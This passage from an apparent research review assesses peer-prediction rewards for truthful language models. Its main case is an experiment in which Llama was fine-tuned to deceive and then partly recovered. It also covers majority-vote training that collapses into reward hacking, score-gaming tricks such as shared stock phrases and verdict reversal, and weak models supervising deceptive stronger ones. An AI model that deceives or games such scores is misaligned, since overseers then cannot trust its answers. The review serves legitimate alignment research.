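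In this case, a rater with a negative impression expects an honest peer to share it 34% of the time, which is just enough to make a negative report worthwhile. Once about 18% of the population always report "positive", she does better by doing the same. By contrast, Shnayder and colleagues found that under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, every starting mix of honest and constant reporters led to honesty whenever there were two possible reports and the raters' impressions were correlated. Their analysis left out strategies that swap the labels. A frozen language model falls between the two methods because its general expectations are fixed, like those of Miller and colleagues' organiser, but it can learn from the earlier answers in its prompt that a participant always says the same thing.

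The same case shows a risk in training on comparisons. The theorems are about average scores, but Qiu and colleagues train on pairs of answers in which one scored higher than the other. When the rater has a negative impression, an honest report scores only 0.05 bits higher on average than a false "positive". Yet her peer is positive 66% of the time, and the false report scores higher whenever that happens, so it would usually win if training used only which report scored higher. Averaging each answer's score over many peers before comparing would reduce this risk.

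*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) comes closest to proving that learning leads to honesty. Two agents judge a series of items, reporting 0 or 1 on each. An agent earns a point if its report matches its peer's report on the same item, and loses a point if it matches the peer's report on the previous item. The agent can tell the truth, reverse its verdict, always report 1 or always report 0. After each item, it learns what each of these four strategies would have earned.

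The paper's first result is that having no regret isn't enough to make agents honest. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, it earns about as much as it would have with the best fixed strategy. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee this. But if both agents ignore the items, neither could have earned anything by being honest, so neither has any regret, and they can go on ignoring the items forever.

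The second result is that agents do settle on an informative strategy if their choices depend only on the total each strategy would have earned so far, and if they commit fast enough to one that is clearly ahead. In the proof, the totals for the constant strategies never move more than one point from zero, because each point won on one item cancels against the next. The totals for telling the truth and for reversing every verdict are always equal and opposite, so one of them can pull ahead. If one agent mostly tells the truth while the other mostly reverses, both lose points until one of them switches. Eventually both tell the truth or both reverse every verdict.

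The theorem doesn't establish which of the two outcomes will occur. If both agents start with no preference, the symmetry of the game makes the outcomes equally likely. Language models that already answer most questions honestly would presumably start closer to the honest outcome, but models trained to deceive might not.

Feng and colleagues added the condition about committing fast enough in November 2026, after a reader found a problem with the convergence claim in the original version. They also report that their simulations drew signals from a distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions, so the simulations don't confirm it. It is still an open question whether any mechanism can guarantee this kind of convergence with more than two possible reports. A language model has far more possible reports, and it learns from the answers it gives, without seeing what every other strategy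 would have earned.

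## Does training on the score make a deceptive model truthful again?

Qiu and colleagues ran one experiment in which they used peer prediction scores to train a model. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, then tried to make it truthful again. The model regained between 50% and 62% of the accuracy it had lost, depending on how long the deceptive training had lasted. It is less clear that peer prediction caused the recovery, because honest copies of Llama wrote most of the candidate answers, and a simpler way of choosing among them might have worked as well.

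Qiu and colleagues hope the score can eventually replace human ratings as a source of rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to write answers that people rate highly, so it may learn to please or mislead the raters. A reward based on peer prediction is supposed to be harder to exploit this way. The recovery experiment is a first step towards testing whether it is.

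### The experiment

The 37,079 questions covered 85 domains and came from seven existing collections, including MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and RACE (reading comprehension). Qiu and colleagues reworded the multiple-choice questions so that every question required a written answer. They used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

1. **Damage.** Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers written by a model. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.
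2. **Answers.** Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions. Three had instructions to answer honestly, and one had instructions to give false but extremely convincing answers.
3. **Scores.** SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, scored each answer by how much it helped predict the other copies' answers.
4. **Pairs.** The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to the same question formed a pair. There were 120,000 pairs in total, or at least three per question.
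5. **Recovery.** The damaged model trained on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), again with LoRA. DPO takes pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and adjusts the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. It needs no separate reward model, and it uses only the order of the two answers, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.
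6. **Test.** Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out questions, using half of the pool for training and half for testing.

For comparison, they repeated the recovery with LLM judges in place of the peer prediction score. The two judges were SmolLM-135M itself and Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times larger. Each judge graded every answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, and those grades were used to form the pairs.

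### How much accuracy came back

Llama 3.1 8B answered 50.80% of the questions correctly before any of this training. Qiu and colleagues damaged it for 2,000, 5,000 or 7,000 steps, then trained each damaged version for up to 6,400 steps on the pairs. Their plot gives figures for only one of the three recovery methods, presumably peer prediction:

| Deceptive steps | Accuracy after damage | +400 steps | +800 | +1,600 | +3,200 | +6,400 | Share of loss regained, at best |
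|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 43.75% | 45.82% | 47.75% | 47.91% | 47.70% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 38.41% | 41.17% | 43.49% | 44.08% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 34.35% | 37.97% | 41.15% | 43.12% | 43.23% | 54% |

The improvement is too large to be sampling error. The gains range from 4.8 to 9.0 percentage points, and the standard error is about 0.4 points if each figure used all of the roughly 18,500 held-out questions. But the abstract's claim that the reward recovered "most of the drop" is overstated. The version with 5,000 steps of damage regained slightly less than half of the accuracy it had lost, and all three versions stopped improving well below the original accuracy. Doubling the recovery training from 3,200 to 6,400 steps made no difference beyond the margin of error.

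The damaged model was also only mildly deceptive. A model that lied on every question would get almost none right, but after 7,000 steps this one still answered 34% correctly, about two thirds as many as the original. Some of the lost accuracy may come from poorer reasoning after training on thousands of bad arguments, rather than from a tendency to lie. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, so it can't show which one the recovery training repaired.

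Training with either judge produced less accurate models than training with peer prediction. The plot shows the judges' curves without printed values, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison with Mistral-7B is more interesting because the other judge, with 135 million parameters, probably can't interpret many of the answers it grades.

Qiu and colleagues also mention that peer prediction training has little effect on an ordinary Llama that nobody has taught to deceive. They give no figures for this, since every recovery run on the plot they cite starts from a damaged model. They take the small effect as a hint that the score already suits ordinary models. It also suggests a limit, because an ordinary Llama gets about half of these questions wrong and its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Training on a score that reliably ranked its right answers above its wrong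 ones would have had plenty of room to raise its accuracy. If the training really left Llama's accuracy unchanged, the experiment demonstrates only the recovery of behaviour that the model already had.

That behaviour was easy to recover. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so deleting the weights added in the first step would restore the original model, with its full 50.80%. The experiment didn't attempt the harder task of teaching a model to tell truths it has never told.

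### Would any filter have done as well?

The four copies that wrote the answers were probably ordinary Llamas that differed only in their instructions. If so, whenever an honest copy's answer scored higher than the deceptive copy's, the damaged model was trained to prefer text that the undamaged model had written. Imitating that text would bring its accuracy back towards 50.80% but not above it, which is roughly what happened.

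Even a weak filter could have this effect. Suppose it rejects one of the four answers and prefers one of the other three at random. If it guessed which to reject, it would reject the deceptive answer 25% of the time and prefer it 25% of the time, so the two effects would cancel. If it rejected the deceptive answer 40% of the time, it would prefer that answer in a third of the remaining cases, or 20% of the time. Out of 120,000 pairs, 48,000 would then favour honesty over deception, twice as many as the 24,000 that would favour deception over honesty. The rest would compare two honest answers.

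Another result in the same paper suggests that the score helped mainly by identifying the deceptive answer. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues used four models of different sizes to measure how well different scores predict whether an answer is correct. The correlation was 0.10 for peer prediction with a 135M expert and 0.24 for a 7B judge. Both correlations are low partly because correctness takes only two values. The judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet it produced the less accurate model in the recovery experiment. A likely reason is that one of the four answers in the recovery experiment was a persuasive lie, which could fool the judge but did little to help predict the honest answers. This explanation is tentative because the two tests used different participants.

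Much simpler methods exist for finding one deceptive answer among three honest ones, most obviously a majority vote on the final answers. Qiu and colleagues object that voting fails on free-form text and depends on a truthful majority, but neither objection applies to this experiment. A program could check the final answers to all the questions by rule, so it could also have compared them with each other, and three of the four participants were honest.

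SmolLM-135M could also have given the deceptive answers low scores because of their style alone. The deceptive copy had instructions to be extremely convincing, and Qiu and colleagues then had a model remove any caveats or admissions that might reveal the deception. The resulting answers may have sounded more confident than the honest ones, or had a different structure, whether or not their content was false. Asking the honest copies to write in the same confident style, and passing their answers through the same clean-up, would remove this difference.

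The recovery experiment has no comparison with majority voting, answer consistency or true labels. The following runs, each starting from the same damaged model, would show what the score adds:

| What the damaged model trains on | What the result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama's answers, without any scoring | How much comes from imitating the original model |
| Random pairs of the four answers | Whether the ranking matters |
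| The most common final answer preferred to the rarest | Whether a simple vote works as well |
| Honest copies' answers preferred to the deceptive copy's | What a perfect lie detector would achieve |
| Correct answers preferred to incorrect ones | What an answer key would achieve |

The last run would also show whether the score causes the remaining gap. If training on true labels also stopped at about 43% after 7,000 deceptive steps, the cause would be DPO or the amount of damage. If it brought the model above 50.80%, the score would be missing much of the information in the answers.

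Qiu and colleagues compare peer prediction with a consistency measure elsewhere, again as predictors of correctness. With a 135M model, the correlation with correctness was 0.10 for peer prediction and 0.04 for consistency. This counts in favour of peer prediction, but a small difference in correlation across all answers is weak evidence of which method would better pick out a single deceptive copy.

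They also raise a similar worry about their evaluations, that the score might only measure how close an answer is to an honest majority. To check, they evaluated both participants from different model families and groups with as many deceptive models as honest ones, and the score still worked. They did not report training on the scores from such groups. A simple extension would be a recovery run with two deceptive copies out of four, where neither a vote nor an odd-one-out filter could rely on a majority.

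### Training on a fixed set of answers

Qiu and colleagues conclude from the recovery that peer prediction is "robust against optimization pressure". Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes a model towards whatever scores well. Under strong pressure, a model may learn to give answers that score well but aren't true, and a reward is robust if this doesn't happen.

The training was offline, so the optimization pressure was weak. All 120,000 pairs existed before the recovery began, and the damaged model never received scores for its own answers. It could learn to prefer the kinds of answers that had won, but the training would not have rewarded it for finding a new way to raise the score. In online training, the model writes new answers after each update, and their scores determine the next update.

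Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that always earns the top score. If each pair came from a fresh set of four answers, the trick would appear in about 48 of the 480,000 answers. At most 0.04% of the preferred answers would contain it, too few to have much effect. Online training, however, could amplify the trick. If each round of updates doubled the odds that the model used it, most answers would contain it after 14 rounds.

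Participants can also game peer prediction with tricks that work only when several of them use the same one, like the stock opening phrase derived from the question. If each participant independently used a particular phrase in one answer out of 10,000, the chance that two of four would use it on the same question is about 6 in 100 million, so the fixed pairs would almost certainly contain no example of this. But if the participants were copies of the model in training, each update would make the phrase more common in all of them, and it would raise their scores more as it became more common.

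Accuracy in the offline run stayed level for the second half of training, which rules out a steady decline caused by mistakes in the ranking. Such a decline was possible because DPO can push a model well beyond the text in its pairs. In another test, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B as the expert and found that models trained on peer prediction earned higher scores, while deceptive training lowered them. If SmolLM-135M was the expert used to choose those models' training pairs too, they had learned more than its quirks, because a second expert also gave them higher scores. But a higher score isn't evidence of truthfulness, since a model that had learned to exploit the score would also earn one.

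The recovery is consistent with Theorem 2, as Qiu and colleagues say, but it provides little support for the theorem. The theorem requires many participants and experts, and the experiment had four participants and one expert. The theorem also concerns participants that might lie to raise their scores, whereas the four copies followed their instructions and would have given the same answers under any scoring rule.

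### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have published a replication or follow-up of the recovery experiment since the paper appeared in January 2026. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues list comparing peer prediction with simple consistency measures as future work. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* describes a related method in which several models judge another model's output and earn rewards based on the mutual information between their reports. The paper includes theorems about online learning, but its method involves no fine-tuning, so it can't show what happens when a model's weights adapt to such a reward.

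The missing experiment is to train a model with online reinforcement learning on the peer prediction score, while regularly checking its answers against answers that the reward never uses. In each round, the model would write several answers to a question, a small expert model would score them against other participants' answers, and the model would be updated to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The computation for scoring should be manageable, since with four participants, a 135M expert needs roughly half as much as four 8B models need to write the answers.

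Researchers would need to run the training experiment in two ways. In the first, only one participant learns while the others stay frozen and honest, which is close to the situation in the theorems. In the second, all the participants learn, so they could drift together towards answers that are easy to predict from each other.

The starting model also determines what the experiment can show. Starting with an ordinary Llama would show whether the score can improve a model that hasn't been made deceptive. Starting with Llama after deceptive fine-tuning would allow a direct comparison with the offline result. A third candidate is MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 7B that became deceptive through RLHF without being instructed to lie. Qiu and colleagues have already used it to test their score as an evaluation, but its deception is closer to what a developer would have to correct in practice.

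At every checkpoint, the researchers would measure accuracy on held-out questions and plot it against the score. They should also have people or stronger models check some of the steps in the answers. The score depends mostly on the reasoning, so a model could keep its final answers correct while filling the rest of the text with whatever is easiest to predict.

The held-out questions should include some where the most predictable answer is not the truthful one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* uses two kinds of test that could be adapted for this. It evaluates methods for getting true answers from a language model without labels, using data in which some feature other than truth stands out and tasks that are impossible to solve. For peer prediction, the first kind of test could use questions with a popular wrong answer. The second could use problems that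 none of the participants can solve, where an honest model should say it doesn't know but a shared guess might score better.

The claim of robustness would have good support if accuracy rose with the score in both versions, over training long enough for simpler rewards, such as a majority vote, to fail. If accuracy rose with the score only while the other participants stayed frozen, developers could still use the score, but they would need a supply of honest peers. If the score kept rising while accuracy fell, the model would have learned to exploit the score.

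## What other training uses agreement between models as its signal?

Several other training methods use signals that resemble Qiu and colleagues' score and also need no answer key. The most similar is Peer-Predictive Self-Training (PST), which also computes a PMI between two models' answers. Internal Coherence Maximization searches for labels that predict one another. Majority-vote training rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, and Peer Elicitation Games reward models for verdicts that carry information about other models' verdicts. The majority-vote results are especially useful because they include long online runs, which show how rewarding agreement can fail.

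### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a group of small models learns from an answer that the group produces together. Two of its authors, Shi Feng and Yiling Chen, also worked on the 2022 paper about whether learning agents become honest.

1. At the start of each pass through the questions, a program puts the models in random order.
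2. The first model answers the question. Each later model reads the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The last answer serves as the reference, because a model that has read the others' attempts can combine the best of them.
3. Each earlier model computes r, which is how much its own answer raises the log-probability that it gives to the reference.
4. The program turns r into a weight between 0 and 1, using the formula σ(-r/τ) = 1/(1 + e^(r/τ)) with τ = 3. A score of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, and a higher score gives a lower weight.
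5. Each earlier model trains on its own answer, with the loss multiplied by the weight. The last model trains on the reference at full strength.

In the train example, suppose participant Y wrote the reference. X's correct answer raised the log-probability of Y's answer by 20 bits, and Z's false answer lowered it by 3 bits. If the models computed these figures themselves and the formula uses natural logarithms, X would train on its answer with a weight of 0.01 and Z with a weight of 0.67.

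Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B together for five passes, using LoRA. The three datasets were SimulEq (simultaneous equations), the MATH-500 problems with integer answers, and MultiArith (arithmetic word problems). The table gives the average accuracy of the three models. Both baselines also train on the models' own answers, and the second keeps only answers that match a majority vote.

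| Training | SimulEq | MATH-500 | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 26.0% | 64.5% |
| Own answers | 15.3% | 26.6% | 64.7% |
| Own answers that match the majority | 15.6% | 26.2% | 65.6% |
| PST | 18.6% | 28.1% | 68.8% |

The average gains from PST are 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points, and PST beat both baselines for every model on every dataset. The gains for single models range from 0.9 to 7.7 points. The standard deviation of accuracy across ten evaluation runs was 1 to 3 points, so the smallest gains may be noise. These runs apparently repeated only the evaluation, not the training.

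PST also beat supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with correct answers, but the comparison is uneven. Those baselines were trained on 500 problems from another collection, while the PST models were trained on the test questions, without the answers. The results therefore don't show whether the improvement carries over to new questions. Feng and colleagues also point out that the best model after PST beats the original group's majority vote, but that model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, already beat the vote by 6 to 13 points before training.

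In an appendix experiment, a second group (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B) improved on the same datasets. Two Llama models of different sizes both improved when trained together. The stronger one had no stronger model to learn from, so the gains don't come only from weaker models copying stronger ones.

Feng and colleagues also measured the generator-verifier gap. One model, the generator, writes several answers to a question, and a verifier model picks the one it gives the highest log-probability. The gap is the accuracy of the picked answers minus the accuracy of the generator's first answers. If the first answers are right 20% of the time and the picked ones 28%, the gap is 8 points. The researchers took the largest gap for each generator across the verifiers, and the total of these gaps fell by 40% on SimulEq, 27% on MATH-500 and 26% on MultiArith. They conclude that the generators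 had learned what the best verifiers could recognise. A gap can also shrink because a generator's answers have become more alike, which leaves the verifier less to choose from, so the accuracy figures are better evidence of improvement.

### Training hardest on the answers that disagree

The weights in PST seem to be reversed. Training on an answer makes a model more likely to repeat it, but in the train example, Z trains on its false answer 68 times as strongly as X trains on its correct one.

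The loss published by Feng and colleagues trains a model on its own answer. They explain that a model whose answer fits badly with the reference needs a larger correction, which pushes it towards the group's decision. This explanation would make sense if the model trained on the reference instead.

For example, suppose a model answers 80 half the time and 180 half the time. If it trains on its own samples with equal weights, the updates towards the two answers cancel on average. If samples of 80 instead get a weight of 0.01 and samples of 180 get 0.67, the model drifts towards 180. The weight acts like a reward in reinforcement learning, and it is highest for the answers that predict the reference worst.

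Neither the main text nor the appendices resolve this. The paper's theorem assumes that a model improves whenever the group's signal is better than the model, and doesn't derive this from the loss. Its equations also imply that every model eventually becomes perfect if at least one starts above zero, but the measured gains mostly levelled off within five passes. No experiment sets all the weights to 1 or reverses them. The self-training baseline has no weights, but its models also don't use each other's answers, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

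Accuracy may have risen for other reasons. When the answers agree, the earlier models' weights are close to zero, so most of the learning happens in the last position. The model there trains at full weight on an answer it wrote after reading the others, which is probably better than one written alone, and the models take turns in that position. The released code may also differ from the loss printed in the paper. Anyone building on PST should check which text each model trains on, then compare the published weights with equal and reversed ones.

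Peer prediction's guarantee of honesty doesn't carry over to PST. Kong and Schoenebeck's argument requires a peer who formed her signal separately, but in PST the model that writes the reference has read the earlier answers. If one model adds an arbitrary phrase and the last model copies it, the phrase helps predict the reference. Each model also computes its own score, so it would score higher if it underestimated the probability of the reference before reading its own answer. Finally, a high score only makes the next update smaller, so the score isn't a payment for the models to maximise.

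### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses one model and looks for agreement across different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wanted to label thousands of claims as true or false without any human labels. Their method gives a set of labels the following score:

ICM score = α × (sum of log P(each label given its claim and all the other labelled claims)) - number of contradictions

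The first term is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can apply, such as "true means mathematically correct". The constant α, which usually starts at 50, sets how much this term counts. The second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as correct, or labelling A as better than B and also B as better than A.

Without the penalty in the second term, the best-scoring labelling may be one that calls everything true. If the model predicts each of 100 identical labels with 99% confidence, the log-probabilities add up to -1.4 bits. A sensible labelling whose labels it predicts with 90% confidence scores -15.2 bits. Two reviewers who always write "sound" agree in the same uninformative way. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty, the search nearly always ended with identical labels on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot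 responses, but rarely did on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

No program can try every possible labelling, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts by assigning random labels to about eight claims, then picks another claim and gives it the label the model rates most likely given the existing ones. It then repairs any contradictions and keeps the result if the score has risen. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a worse result, which helps it escape a bad start. Each claim takes about two to four rounds. The model then trains on the finished labels.

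The table compares the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on labels from three sources. The reference labels are the correct ones, except on Alpaca, where they come from crowd workers.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
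| Guessing which of two blog authors is male | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People got only 60% on the last task, so the method can recover an ability that training on human labels would not have produced. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant as high on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety but lower ones for mathematics and code.

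ICM can only find a concept that already stands out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. They also found that ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, which would include its misunderstandings. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses ICM and similar methods as searches for the behaviour that is jointly most likely under a pretrained model. In its theorem, self-improvement succeeds when the model's prior is close to the true distribution of the data. Peer prediction with a language model needs a similar assumption.

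### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority voting provides a simpler reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model writes 64 answers to each test question. The most common final answer serves as the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. The model then trains on 32 of the answers and repeats the process, so the labels change as the model does.

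After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over three mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its GPQA score fell slightly. The trained model's individual answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so it had learned to do more than repeat those votes.

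Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to how scattered the wrong answers are. At the start of training on AIME, the vote identified the right answer to only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the 64 answers include 10 copies of one wrong answer, 6 correct answers and 48 other wrong answers, all different. The vote wrongly rewards the 10 copies and rejects the 6 correct answers, but it correctly rejects the other 48, so 75% of the rewards are correct. Yet every rewarded answer is wrong, so training on this question alone would reinforce the mistake.

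When the majority vote on a question is wrong, other questions can outweigh the mistake. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured how each question changes a model's weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from the other questions in the batch. On five models, majority votes and correct answers produced updates in the same direction, within the margin of error. Flipping 30% of the correct labels at random didn't change the direction, but flipping the same share by a rule that applied to every question changed it.

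The same reasoning probably applies to peer prediction scores. Frequent ranking mistakes may do little harm if each is specific to one question, but a slight preference for a certain style could add up across thousands of questions.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, by Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), reports less favourable results for TTRL. Across three models and two benchmarks, 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. Llama 3.2 3B's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but its accuracy fell on more than half of the problems. Stronger models lost accuracy on far fewer problems, only 0.8% of MATH-500 for Qwen3-4B. Once a model settled on a wrong majority answer, the correct one almost disappeared from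 its samples and rarely came back.

Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, found that on problems outside the training set, the majority answer changed from wrong to right about three times as often as it would from resampling alone. The difference may come from the training data. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on small test sets, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions. Wilson and colleagues also found that training on correct answers eventually gave better results.

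Longer training can destroy the signal. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same kind of reward on about 17,000 competition problems. For the first few hundred steps, the model improved about as fast as one trained on correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward jumped. By then it was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Repeating one answer earns the highest possible reward, since identical answers always match the majority.

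*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed, then answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, under every combination of training settings it tried.

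Encouraging a model to keep giving varied answers helps only partly. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that, in a simplified model of training on one problem, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order of popularity. It can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the majority. In their experiment on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers compared with ordinary TTRL.

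A PMI reward should resist the collapse to a single answer better than a vote does, because the expert would already assign that answer a high probability after seeing the earlier answers in Qiu and colleagues' prompts. A repeated mistake specific to one question is harder to discourage, because one copy of the wrong answer still helps predict another.

### Judges that score one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* introduces Peer Elicitation Games (PEG), in which a generator model answers questions and three judge models label each answer "correct" or "incorrect". Each judge's score depends only on how its labels relate to the other judges' labels.

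1. A program splits a batch of questions into two halves. The experiments used batches of eight.
2. For each pair of judges and each half, it counts how often the two gave each combination of verdicts.
3. It multiplies the number of times both said "correct" by the number of times both said "incorrect". From this it subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The result is the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts.
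4. It multiplies the determinants for the two halves. A judge's score is the sum of these products over all the other judges.

Suppose each half contains two right and two wrong answers, and the other judge labels all of them correctly. The table shows what a judge would earn from this pair:

| What the judge does | Determinant in each half | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every answer correctly | 2 × 2 - 0 × 0 = 4 | 16 |
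| Calls one wrong answer correct in each half | 2 × 1 - 1 × 0 = 2 | 4 |
| Always says "correct" | 2 × 0 - 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every verdict | 0 × 0 - 2 × 2 = -4 | 16 |

A judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero, which rules out the lazy equilibria of the original method. But a judge that reverses every verdict scores as high as an honest one, even if no other judge does this, because reversing flips the sign of both halves of the score and multiplying them cancels the flips. Under Miller and colleagues' method, a lone reviewer who reversed every verdict would score lower than an honest one.

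The paper proves that no strategy has a higher expected score than honesty, whatever the other judges do, though another strategy can tie with it, as in the last row. The proof assumes that the questions in a batch are similar, that each judge uses one strategy throughout, and that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is known. The last assumption is doubtful in the experiments, where two of the three judges belonged to the Qwen family. The paper also has a theorem that learning leads to honesty, but it requires the judges to stay close to an honest strategy from the start, which excludes the reversing judge.

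PEG does not change the models' weights. Over ten rounds, it adjusts each judge's probability that an answer is correct, favouring verdicts that score higher. The judges then vote. With judges of about 7 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU reached 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative in the paper. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it reached 87.0%, compared with 78.0%. On GPQA it was only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

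On MMLU, the three judges started with accuracies of 42%, 46% and 63%, and all finished between 68% and 69%. The adjustment probably helped mainly by pooling what the judges knew. A diagram in the paper shows untruthful judges losing rewards, but none of the experiments included a judge told to lie.

### How the methods compare

The first row describes Qiu and colleagues' score as they used it in the recovery experiment.

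| Method | Who scores | What the method compares | Do weights change? | Is honesty an equilibrium? | Tested on deceptive models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues' score | A separate expert model | Different participants' answers to the same question | Yes, but not the expert's | Yes, under the theorems' assumptions | Yes |
| PST | Each model scores its own answer | A model's answer and the last model's answer | Yes | No proof, and the classical one doesn't apply | No |
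| ICM | One pretrained model | Labels for different claims | Yes, after the search | Doesn't apply, since no agents compete for a score | No |
| Majority-vote rewards | A program that counts votes | One model's final answers to the same question | Yes | Not in general, and any shared answer earns the full reward | No |
| PEG | A formula applied to the judges' verdicts | Pairs of judges' verdicts on a batch of answers | No | Yes, but reversing every verdict earns as much | No |

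## Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one this way?

Qiu and colleagues claim that a weak expert is an advantage. In their tests, peer prediction became harder to deceive as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, measured by parameter count. They call this inverse scaling because performance falls as the expert grows. LLM judges, by contrast, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. If inverse scaling holds generally, developers could use small models they already trust to check the strongest ones.

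Supervision can mean several things. A weak expert might detect lies that a strong model was instructed to tell, or distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The hardest case is supervising a model that knows something the expert can't check. The experiments provide fairly good evidence about instructed lies and mixed evidence about right and wrong answers, but they don't test the hardest case.

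### How the test measures deception

The participants in each group were copies of one model: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 27B. They differed only in their prompts, which told them either to answer honestly or to deceive. Groups had two or four members, though Llama groups had up to 16. The six experts were SmolLM models with 135 and 360 million parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion.

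Qiu and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that uses the score to estimate the probability that an answer came from an honest participant. They measured its cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the truth. A lower loss means that the score is more resistant to deception. If half of the answers are honest, a regression that has learned nothing assigns 50% to every answer and has a loss of 0.693, while one that always assigns 74% to the truth has a loss of 0.30. The plotted losses range from about 0.3 to 0.75.

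A loss above 0.693 is odd because an ordinary regression can always ignore the grade, so it can't do worse than that on the data used to fit it. The judges' results must come either from new data or from a regression that has to treat a higher grade as a sign of honesty. Qiu and colleagues describe the measure as how well scores "positively predict" honesty, which suggests the second explanation. In that case, the judges did prefer deceptive answers. If the losses come from new data, they may only show that the grades didn't help predict honesty.

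The judges were also at a disadvantage because each gave only a whole number from 1 to 10, while the experts' scores used the probability of every token in an answer. As a judge, SmolLM-360M gave average grades above 9 in every subject to both honest and deceptive answers, so it could hardly distinguish between them. Qiu and colleagues tested whether showing judges six graded examples first, or three for the SmolLM models, would help, but the comparison with peer prediction changed little. A fairer comparison would use the probability the judge assigns to each possible grade, which may contain information that a single number loses.

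### How wide the gaps were

The experts have 135 million to 7 billion parameters, so the 2B participants are 0.3 to 15 times the size of the experts, the 8B participants 1 to 59 times, and the 27B participants 4 to 200 times. In this experiment, only SmolLM-135M scoring Gemma 2 27B had a ratio above 100, and the next largest ratio was 75. The paper's abstract mentions models of up to 405 billion parameters, but the 405B model appears only in a ranking of honest models.

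The expert's model family also varied with the gap. For any group of participants, the two widest gaps came from SmolLM experts and the rest from Qwen2.5 experts. Some of the improvement at wide gaps could therefore come from how SmolLM was trained rather than from its size. Testing experts of several sizes from a single family, down to the smallest, would separate the two effects.

Qiu and colleagues also report that the loss fell as they added participants, and they see this as support for Theorem 2. But the added participants were copies of the same model, while the theorem is about a large group whose priors differ.

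### The juror account

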